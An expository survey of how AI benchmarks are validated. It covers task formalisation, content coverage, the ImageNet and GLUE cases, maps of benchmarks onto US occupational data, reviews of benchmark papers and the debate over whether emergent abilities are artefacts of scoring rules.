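*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) distinguishes two ways to specify a task. An intensional description says in words which outputs should go with which inputs, as in "translate English into German". An extensional description is a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs. To turn the first into the second, the builder has to write instructions for the people who supply the examples. In one example, the task is to classify whether one sentence entails another, but workers are told to judge whether sentence B could "normally" also describe a situation that sentence A describes well. This makes the task partly about what is normal instead of only about logic, and some workers will answer differently as a result.

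These decisions make up the task formalisation. A model's score depends only on the resulting dataset, but people who quote the score usually describe the task in words.

Schlangen distinguishes verifying a dataset from validating it. The builder verifies it by confirming that each answer is correct under the task description, and validates it by arguing that the examples together represent the task well. A thousand accurately captioned photographs of giraffes would pass verification as a test of image description but fail validation, because they represent only the task of describing giraffes. Builders have standard methods for verification, such as comparing the answers of several annotators, but validation is less formal.

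If a benchmark is supposed to test an ability, its builder also has to explain how the task is connected to that ability. Schlangen reconstructs the usual argument, which most papers leave implicit. Let $C_T$ be the capabilities that task $T$ requires, and $C_L$ the capabilities that competent language users have. If $C_T \subseteq C_L$, a model that has acquired $C_T$ is a step towards competent language use. The strength of this argument depends on how $C_T$ is described. Researchers can test a description that could be false, such as "this task requires working out the grammatical structure of a sentence". Saying only that the task requires the ability to do the task is uninformative, because that is true of every task.

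### Whether a general ability has a universe of items

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can represent a general ability such as "language understanding" or "visual understanding". The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

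The argument is roughly that every dataset is finite and comes from particular people, places and years. A builder who calls a dataset representative therefore has to say what it represents. A claim about understanding language in any context doesn't define a set of items to sample from, so the builder has nothing to compare the dataset with, however large it is.

A test builder can sample from a domain too large to list if its boundaries are clear. Nobody can list every addition problem, but anyone can tell that 17 + 58 is one, and a builder can state a range of numbers and draw from it at random. Language understanding and reasoning are harder to sample because people disagree about what belongs in them. Even if people agreed on a list, they would still need to decide how much of the test each entry should take up.

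Raji and colleagues leave one way open for tests of abilities, because they say that if general benchmarks were legitimate, their builders would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of the abilities concerned. The tasks they found looked more like "samples of convenience". Freiesleben tries to supply such a theory by proposing that builders draw up a network of abilities before building any benchmark. This gives them a universe of tasks to sample from, but only readers who accept the theory will accept that universe.

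Benchmark builders can reply more simply by claiming less. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context, which is how DARPA's programme began, with speech recognition and machine translation. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers build and use datasets, draws on Schlangen to explain why such benchmarks are easier to justify. If a task has a real use, the builder needs to show that the task matches that use and that the dataset resembles what the system would encounter in practice. The builder of a task that stands for an ability must show that success depends on capabilities that can be defined without mentioning the task and that carry over to other tasks.

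When a task is as narrow as sorting a firm's invoices, the firm's accountants can decide whether a document belongs in the test. But a well-defined narrow task can still be useless. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who complained in 2012 that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

### Which sequences belong in a sequence benchmark

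Freiesleben's description of sequence continuation admits far more than number puzzles, as these examples show.

| Kind of rule | Example | Next symbol | Knowledge or skill involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant difference | 4, 7, 10, 13 | 16 | Subtraction and addition |
| Sum of the two previous terms | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 | 21 | Relating three terms at once |
| Two interleaved series | 2, 50, 4, 45, 6, 40 | 8 | Separating the two series |
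| Growing steps through the alphabet | A, C, F, J | O | Alphabetical order |
| Every second day | Monday, Wednesday, Friday | Sunday | Names and order of the days |

The builder might use only arithmetic sequences, in which each term differs from the last by the same amount, because they are easy to generate by the thousand and easy to mark. A short program that adds the last difference to the last term would then score 100%. Given the Fibonacci numbers in the second row, the same program outputs 18 instead of 21.

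The choice of items can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gets 98% of the arithmetic sequences right and 40% of each of the other four kinds, while model B gets 94% and 80%. Model A wins the arithmetic benchmark by 4 points, but if all five kinds count equally, A scores 51.6% and B scores 82.8%. Increasing the number of arithmetic items from 500 to 50,000 would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

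How to judge which items belong in a benchmark depends on the claim it is meant to support. If sequence continuation is to serve as one part of a reasoning test, psychologists who know a theory of reasoning have to judge the items against it. They might well reject the weekday item, because a model or person could fail it just by not knowing the English names of the days. A software company that wants a model to fill in spreadsheet columns should look instead at what its customers type. Their columns would probably contain many dates and invoice numbers and hardly any Fibonacci numbers, so a benchmark made mostly of sequences with constant differences could be a fair sample for that company.

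### What must hold for ImageNet to measure image classification

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 to 2017 it was the basis of a yearly competition. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers treated the fall as progress in computer vision. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what has to be true for these error rates to hold for image classification in general. Apart from the statistical conditions and agreement with other benchmarks, they set three conditions on content:

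1. The problem posed to the models captures the essential aspects of image classification.
2. The photographs adequately represent the relevant classes.
3. The error definition reflects how well a model classifies.

Under the rules of the competition, a model sees a photograph and names five of 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider this consistent with established practice in the field. The organisers picked the classes mostly at random from more than 5,000 in the full database. The database takes its categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words that Freiesleben and Zezulka call a widely accepted basis. Raji and colleagues are less satisfied, because the makers of WordNet had a different purpose and the classes range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". Random selection makes the 1,000 classes representative of the database, but the builders still need a reason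 to think the database represents the things people want classified.

The organisers also wanted to test fine distinctions, and 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Each class has about the same number of test images, so dogs make up about 12% of the score. A model that improved from 60% to 90% on dogs and stayed the same on everything else would gain 3.6 points overall, about the same as the error rate of the best model in 2015.

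The builders sought photographs that varied in size, pose and lighting. They collected images through web searches, had at least ten online workers label each one, and discarded those on which the workers disagreed. This made the labels more reliable, but it probably also removed hard-to-recognise photographs, which a general classifier must handle too. Raji and colleagues report a further bias in the sources. An analysis of the 2011 version traced 45% of the images to the United States, 1% to China and 1.2% to India. Another study found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures for words such as "wedding" and "spice".

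Each photograph has one official label, although an estimated 20% have several plausible ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard this single label as probably the most fundamental limitation of the data. The organisers partly compensated by counting an answer as correct if one of its five guesses was the official label.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet error rates do not measure error on image classification in general, partly because nobody has a definition of "image classification" that goes much beyond a list of existing datasets. Raji and colleagues' objection therefore applies even to this fairly concrete task. Freiesleben and Zezulka do accept the weaker claim that models which do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image datasets, which is enough for tracking engineering progress. The evidence for this claim comes from tests on other datasets, including a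 rebuilt ImageNet, and could not have come from an argument about content.

### Missing content and irrelevant demands

A test can omit relevant parts of what it is supposed to measure, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. Its scores can also depend on something irrelevant, which they call construct-irrelevant variance.

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) is a documented case of missing content. According to Raji and colleagues, its builders informally asked their own colleagues for tasks and received 30 proposals. They filtered these mainly on practical grounds, such as licences, complicated formats and whether models still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues count two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. Models only had to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. The tasks did not cover pragmatics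 (how context changes what a speaker means) or properly test negation.

GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, added formats such as question answering, but its eight tasks still fell far short of covering all of language. Microsoft nonetheless announced in January 2021 that a model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

A benchmark's output format can easily introduce an irrelevant demand. If a number-sequence benchmark accepts answers only inside curly brackets, a model that correctly writes "The next number is 21" gets no credit, so the score partly measures how well the model follows formatting instructions. ImageNet's use of a single label per image has a similar effect. If a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard and a mug, a model that recognises both still has to guess which one ImageNet's workers named. Allowing five guesses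 reduces the problem, but two models' scores may still differ partly because one has learned the workers' labelling habits better.

Irrelevant features can also make a test too easy. Schlangen describes a benchmark from 2015 in which models answered questions about pictures. Other researchers soon found that models without access to the pictures performed competitively, because the wording of the questions gave away many of the answers. In 2017 another group built a less biased dataset for the same task. Builders of other benchmarks can run the same kind of check with little work. For example, if a multiple-choice sequence test is stripped of its sequences and only the answer options remain, every model should fall to chance.

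*MEQA* (2025), a scheme for grading question-and-answer benchmarks, gives low grades for coverage to benchmarks that focus on only one area of their subject. It gives low grades for discriminant validity to benchmarks on which a model can do well through better programming skills without knowing the subject.

Researchers who give psychological tests to language models often reword the items or write new ones to avoid contamination. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, warns that the new items may miss part of the construct or introduce extraneous factors, and that researchers rarely check for these problems.

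### How testers check content

Test developers usually start with a blueprint, a table that lists the parts of the domain and how many items each should have. A blueprint for the sequence benchmark could cross the five kinds of rule with three levels of difficulty, which gives 15 cells. The builder then uses stratified sampling to draw a fixed number of items from each cell. With 20 items per cell, the benchmark has 300 items, and 60 of them are arithmetic sequences, even if the builder could generate far more of that kind than of the others.

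Experts then rate the items for relevance. C. H. Lawshe, who worked on employment tests, proposed a simple statistic for this in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether the skill in an item is essential to the job, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If $n_e$ of $N$ members call it essential, the content validity ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The content validity ratio runs from −1, when no expert calls a test item essential, to 1, when all of them do. If 8 of 10 experts call an item essential, the ratio is 0.6. But if each expert decided by tossing a coin, 8 or more would still choose "essential" about 5.5% of the time, so at least 9 must choose it to meet the usual 5% threshold.

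Such ratings can identify items that don't belong, but they don't show which items are missing. A panel could rate every arithmetic sequence as essential without noticing that the benchmark has no letter sequences. To find such gaps, the builder has to check the items against the blueprint or ask the experts what is missing.

*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, has a blueprint that links its tasks to specific competencies. Its builders also asked 221 outside raters in 45 countries to judge how authentic the tasks were and how adequate the marking criteria were. The raters included teachers, assessment specialists, academics and some learners. After excluding 20 people who seemed to be cheating or giving the same answer throughout, the builders had 1,447 ratings.

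The results were weaker than the panel's size suggests. The raters did not agree strongly with each other, and 27–33% of the variation in ratings came from some raters being consistently harsher than others. Each item had only about three raters on average. Three raters deciding by coin toss would unanimously approve one item in eight, so even unanimous approval is weak evidence for an individual item. The builders largely agree and treat the averages for whole competencies as more informative.

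*The AI Skills Shift* (2026) shows that stratified sampling can leave few tasks in each stratum. Its 263 tasks cover 35 workplace skills at three levels of difficulty. Every skill is represented, which a random draw would not have guaranteed, but there are only seven or eight tasks per skill, and two or three per skill at each level of difficulty. If graders marked each task right or wrong, a model with a 50% success rate on a skill would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points on that skill. The test could therefore support conclusions about performance across all the skills much better than a comparison of two models on negotiation alone.

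A blueprint can also reveal gaps in an existing benchmark. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) used the format of TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. The researchers compared their plan with official lists of what workers do and found that they needed more tasks, particularly in writing and design. For each category of skill, they then took the people employed in occupations that use it and calculated what share did work that their tasks represented.

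### Mapping benchmarks onto the American labour market

Anyone who claims that an AI agent can do people's jobs needs a list of what jobs involve. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, comes close to a ready-made blueprint because it breaks occupations down into written task statements.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used O*NET to examine 43 benchmarks with a total of 72,342 items. They built two classifications from it, one with 23 job families, such as legal work or management, and one with 41 work activities, such as getting information or coordinating with others. For the larger benchmarks, they sampled items in batches until new ones added little coverage, which left 10,288 items. They then asked GPT-5 to assign each item to every matching category in both classifications. In a sample of 90 items, agreement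 between two human annotators and GPT-5 was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for activities.

| Benchmark | Content | Items | Coverage of job families | Coverage of work activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional work in many occupations | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany | Work in a simulated software company | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| SWE-bench | Software repairs | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
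| WebShop | Online shopping | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| All 43 together | | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, covers several times as much as WebShop with less than a fiftieth of the items. The coverage figures are consistent with counting 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 activities as covered, and a family counts if even one item matches it. Coverage of 56.5% therefore does not mean that the benchmarks test more than half of what Americans do at work.

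Most of the benchmark items fall under computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital, yet management receives only 1.4% of the items and legal work 0.3%. They attribute this pattern largely to convenience, because builders favour work with clear instructions and results that a program can check. They also mention a possible defence, that software is useful in many other kinds of work. That may justify the effort that goes into programming benchmarks, but it doesn't make a programming score a measure of legal work.

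Wang and colleagues also warn that an item can be relevant to an occupation without representing it. Many benchmarks use simplified versions of real tasks. In their data, 27.0% of items needed only one activity, while 32.6% needed four or more.

The results depend heavily on how a study does the matching. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found that they covered only 24, with gaps in physical and managerial work. Yet it assigned whole benchmarks, and some of the matches are very loose. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks, including MMLU, an academic multiple-choice test that can cover facts a nurse needs but doesn't test how well a model cares for anybody. One of the two benchmarks under "Developing Objectives and Strategies" is the bar exam.

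*A benchmark map of the US economy*, which the company Mercor published in October 2026, sets a stricter standard. Following Wang and colleagues, it has a language model match items from 29 benchmarks to O*NET, but it matches them to individual task statements and counts a task as covered only if at least five items match it. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The company sells evaluations and training data to AI developers and other firms (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*), so it stands to gain if customers believe that existing benchmarks have large gaps.

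Some of this gap comes from how Mercor selected benchmarks. It left out those that leading models have nearly solved and limited the number per job family. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list biases the estimate downwards by an unknown amount. The 90% figure also relies on another study's language-model estimates of how long workers spend on each task.

Mercor finds that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a larger total wage bill, whereas Wang and colleagues see little alignment between benchmark coverage and economic value. Mercor's limit per job family may explain much of this apparent disagreement, because it removes most of the excess programming benchmarks that dominate Wang and colleagues' data. Within law, Mercor's map still shows heavy coverage of lawyers' tasks but almost no coverage of legal secretaries' and court clerks' tasks.

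O*NET is itself incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports on a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose researchers collected 2,726 accounts of daily duties from 132 workers in six occupations. They found 79 duties with no equivalent in the database, which had 118 entries for those occupations. O*NET covered 79% of the tasks that other workers reported, and the researchers' own list covered 89%. A benchmark that matched O*NET perfectly would still miss about a fifth of those tasks.

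Benchmark builders can also exclude parts of O*NET on purpose. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) notes that GDPval's builders used O*NET to find economically significant knowledge work and left out construction and physical movement. In the seven construction occupations the paper examines, 137 of 169 task statements involve physical movement. The omission is reasonable if people cite GDPval scores as evidence about knowledge work, but not if they cite them as evidence about the whole economy.

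*JobBench* (2026) draws on the same database but uses survey data to select tasks that workers would like to delegate to AI. It argues that benchmarks such as GDPval, by focusing on economic value, frame AI as a replacement for workers. A high JobBench score is therefore evidence that a model can do the tasks workers want help with, but little evidence about its performance on tasks they would rather keep.

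## How often published benchmarks argue for their validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what its builders say it measures. The reviewers' standard for evidence was low. They counted the use of real coding tasks, but also authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better.

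### How the reviewers coded the papers

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the titles and abstracts and kept 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those papers and kept 445. In a check on 50 papers, the model kept eight of the nine that a person had marked as relevant. Nine papers are too few to estimate reliably how many relevant ones it discarded from the full set.

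The reviewers' questions covered the phenomenon the benchmark is about, the task, the metric and the claim. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether an answer exactly matches the official one. The claim is whatever the authors conclude from the scores. The task corresponds to the task formalisation, and the metric to the error definition.

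One reviewer coded each paper, and for 46 papers a second reviewer did so independently. Across 30 questions, the two gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Bean and colleagues also report a corrected figure, the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $k$ is the number of possible answers. Reviewers who answered at random would average 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The mean was 0.524, which is moderate, but agreement varied widely between questions. Reviewers nearly always agreed on whether a benchmark was publicly available (0.939). They agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defines what it measures, for a kappa of 0.073. Two reviewers who each said yes to a random 78% of papers would have agreed more often, about 66% of the time.

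### What the papers reported

The last column of the table gives the kappa for the question behind each figure.

| Kind of validity | What the paper or benchmark does | Share | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Defines what it measures | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| Content | Has a contested definition | 47.8% of definitions | 0.317 |
| Content | Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.146 |
| Content | Selects items to cover a defined task space (targeted sampling) | 55.2% | 0.122 |
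| Content | Selects items by a stated rule (criterion sampling) | 46.2% | 0.122 |
| Content | Draws items at random | 17.1% | 0.122 |
| Content | Takes readily available items (convenience sampling) | 27.0% or 39.3% | 0.122 |
| Content (error definition) | Scores by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% | 0.512 |
| Content (statistics) | Gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not given |
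| Concurrent | Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 0.220 |
| Criterion | Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% | 0.447 |
| Any | Offers some evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |

The figures on definitions are uncertain. Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a popular account of the review, that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, so the 78.2% presumably includes unclear definitions. The review calls a definition contested when the term has many possible meanings or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". It puts the contested share at 47.8%, but its appendix lists 225 contested cases and 203 widely agreed ones, which would make the share about 53%. A contested term is not necessarily a fault in a benchmark, because the builder can state which meaning the items follow and readers can decide whether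 it suits their purpose.

Reviewers found the claims consistent with the paper's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. This is a good result for the benchmark builders, although consistency is easy to achieve when the definition is loose.

Few benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a request in plain English. Tasks invented for the benchmark appear in 40.7% of benchmarks, and 28.5% use only such tasks. In one of these, models read fictional conversations and answer questions about what the participants believe. Other benchmarks use partly realistic tasks, such as shopping on a mock website, or exam-style questions.

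The review reports two inconsistent totals for the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling. It first reports that 12.3% relied on it exclusively and "another 27.0%" did so in part, which adds up to 39.3%, but later gives the total as 27.0%. The other sampling figures slightly favour 39.3%. Benchmarks that used a single method make up 47.6%, so if every benchmark used at least one of the four methods, the remaining 52.4% used two or more, and the totals for the four methods should add up to at least 152.4%. They add up to 157.8% with the higher figure and 145.5% with the lower one. The lower figure is therefore possible only if at least about 3.5% of the benchmarks used none of the four methods. Both figures are rough, since the kappa for this question was 0.122.

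Convenience sampling can subtly distort the content of a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it does with larger numbers. Exam questions can also have ordinary flaws. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, surveys 39 papers that released such benchmarks between 2013 and 2025. Of these, 23% reported no quality control, and several of the papers using human exams assumed the questions were good.

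Exact matching was the only metric in 40.7% of the benchmarks, though it is harder to defend for tasks where a correct answer can take many forms than for arithmetic. Only 17.1% used a language model as a judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. In 84% of the papers there were no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers have to judge for themselves whether a small lead is noise.

For concurrent validity, reviewers required a comparison of results with earlier benchmarks, not just a discussion of them. But a paper could meet this requirement by reporting that models score lower on the new benchmark than on an old one, which doesn't show that the two rank models alike. The 35.2% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of papers with evidence of concurrent validity.

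The 31.2% for criterion validity is much more misleading. Reviewers could answer that a paper compared its results with a more realistic setting, that it did not, or that the benchmark was itself realistic. The appendix lists 23 papers that made the comparison and 119 benchmarks that reviewers considered realistic already, and the 31.2% matches the two groups combined. Only about 5% of the papers made a comparison, such as comparing a model's score on medical exam questions with its usefulness to practising doctors. Reviewers also seem to have been generous in calling benchmarks realistic, since they described about a quarter that way but found complete real-world tasks in fewer than a tenth.

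### What a review of papers can establish

All these figures describe what authors wrote. A paper may leave out careful checks that its team made, or argue at length for a benchmark whose scores mean little. Missing evidence leaves open whether a benchmark's scores are valid, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it cites the review and concludes that the systematic lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Finding out whether scores are valid requires a study of the scores themselves, such as a medical trial that Bean also led.

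Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their collection misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist venues. It also ends in 2024, so it excludes newer benchmarks such as GDPval.

### The eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings:

1. Define the phenomenon and say which parts of it the benchmark leaves out.
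2. Measure only that phenomenon, for example by testing separately whether models can produce the required answer format.
3. Build a representative dataset, preferably with random or stratified sampling.
4. Report the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by holding back some items.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse errors to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.
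8. Justify the choice of task and metric.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, which does fairly well. Its builders described the kind of problem it contains, had annotators write original problems, and reported standard deviations over several runs. But they published no error analysis, and Bean and colleagues recommend adding a held-out set. When other researchers wrote similar new problems, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are less satisfied when people treat its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning".

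*Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 such recommendations from 52 studies of how to evaluate AI. One academic who reviewed Bean and colleagues' study called their recommendations well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper. The study does not test whether benchmarks that follow its checklist agree better with other benchmarks or predict real outcomes better, so the case for the checklist rests on general principles of measurement.

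### Reviews of critical studies and safety benchmarks

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre collected criticism of benchmarks instead of the benchmarks themselves. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, started from Raji and colleagues' paper on general-purpose benchmarks and followed references and citations outwards. They gathered about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss problems with benchmarks, and left out papers that introduce new ones. A collection of critics can't show how common a fault is, but it does lead to detailed studies of particular cases:

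- A study of four benchmarks for fairness in language processing found that their builders had left concepts such as "stereotypes" unspecified.
- A comparison of clinical benchmarks with what medical practitioners said they needed found no benchmarks at all for the most urgently requested tasks.
- A study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks found that only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and that no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

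Safety benchmarks, which test for harms such as toxic output, have similar gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass–fail rate, which counts a rude reply and dangerous medical advice as equal failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The review also found that 68% tested single exchanges, although people often use these systems over many turns. Yu and colleagues say their counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements.

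Yu and colleagues also found that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, compared with the 16.0% that Bean and colleagues report. Most of this difference probably comes from the two reviews' different criteria. Yu and colleagues counted a disclaimer as enough, while Bean and colleagues required an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test.

Benchmarks also cover subjects unevenly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to a list of model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. The tendency to make things up accounted for 61.6% of the coverage it found, and no question covered self-replication or evading human oversight.

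### Changes since 2024

Far more benchmarks have appeared since Bean and colleagues' collection ended. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, the independent researcher Chao Wang (2026) used a language model to find and classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks between January 2022 and August 2026. Of these, 5,734 came from the first eight months of 2026, almost 13 times as many as Bean and colleagues reviewed. Benchmark designs have also changed. The table below shows shares of papers from January to August of each year, and a paper can fall into several rows.

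| Feature | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests agents that use tools or act in an environment | 9.0% | 28.3% |
| Scores against reference answers or with a fixed metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Scores by running code or checking the resulting state | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Uses a language model as a judge | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Uses human judges | 9.8% | 4.7% |

Bean and colleagues' figure for exact matching therefore probably overstates how common it is now. Checking what an agent accomplished can bring a test closer to real work. A model that judges answers is another instrument that needs validation, and it may share blind spots with the models it grades or with the model that wrote the questions. Over the whole period, 22.2% of the papers combined model-generated material with a model as judge, although most of these also used human or real-world material.

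Wang confirmed that 99 of 100 sampled papers belonged in the collection but did not measure how accurately the model had coded their designs. The larger shifts in the table would remain even with a 5% coding error rate in each year. Wang's categories do not cover construct validity. None of these 2026 reviews applies Bean and colleagues' full set of questions to later papers.

The closest comparison concerns statistics. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited a sample of papers from 2024 to 2026 that use a language model as a judge, and about 46% of the eligible ones reported uncertainty. This is almost three times Bean and colleagues' 16.0%, but it is poor evidence of improvement because the audit looked for papers that use a model judge to compare systems, whether or not they introduce a benchmark, and its period overlaps with the last year of Bean and colleagues' collection.

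## What counts as an error

Bean and colleagues found that four in five of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching, which accepts only the official answer. A benchmark's builder could instead give partial credit, run software tests, have a language model grade the answers, or subtract points for mistakes. The same answers can get different scores under these rules, which sometimes changes how models rank, so the definition of an error helps determine what a benchmark measures.

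ImageNet gives a model credit if any of its five guesses matches the official label, and this rule can produce scores that defy common sense. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that answers miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit. A model that answers standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, even if the picture shows a dog sitting on a street. When experts listed every label that fitted each photograph and researchers rescored the models against those lists, the ranking held up but the gaps between models shrank. This supports the suspicion that some models had partly learned the workers' labelling habits.

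### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the model gets credit only if all ten steps are right, which happens with probability $p^{10}$. If each correct step earns a tenth of a point instead, the average score is $p$.

| Chance of getting each step right | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
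|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |

Between the third row and the last, partial credit rises by 9 points and the all-or-nothing score by more than 55. Both scores describe the same model accurately. Nine correct steps out of ten are of little use to someone who wants a model to carry out a bank transfer, but a developer checking whether training is helping would learn more from partial credit.

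This arithmetic mattered in a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size, after which performance rose steeply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models. Safety researchers took this seriously because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

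In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule could explain many of these jumps. They assumed that a model's chance $p$ of getting a single token right (a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits) improves smoothly as the model grows. For an answer of $L$ tokens, and with errors treated as independent,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

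Accuracy then stays near zero for a long time before climbing steeply, as in the last column of the table, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. With exact matching, the models showed the familiar jump on longer answers. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the official answer. By this measure, the improvement looked smooth. They also generated more test problems, because a small test can miss a weak ability. A model with $p = 0.50$ in the ten-step example would score zero on a 100-item test about nine times out of ten. On the larger test, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

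Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks with 39 preferred scoring rules. More than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two of these rules, exact matching and a multiple-choice score that counts only the top-ranked option. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so this pattern is not simply the result of nearly every task using only those two rules. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability a model gives an answer and the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by counting only reconstructions whose error fell below a cutoff. They did not claim that language models can never acquire an ability suddenly.

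Critics replied that partial-credit scores can be smooth because they measure the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487. The correct answer is 9724, so the model's answer may be wrong by only one token, but it is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance correlated poorly with exact matching, which is presumably what users care about.

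Other researchers found jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, during training. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer all began to improve sharply once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a threshold. This jump is relative to training loss rather than model size, so it does not directly contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' curves, but it does rule out scoring as the only cause.

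*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that fits both sides. The researchers trained small networks many times from different random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped, but the average rose more gradually because the share of successful runs was growing. If a developer trains only one model per size, the curve can therefore look sudden or smooth by luck. Berti and colleagues report that the two clusters remained visible under continuous scoring. They also report a study of two leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks.

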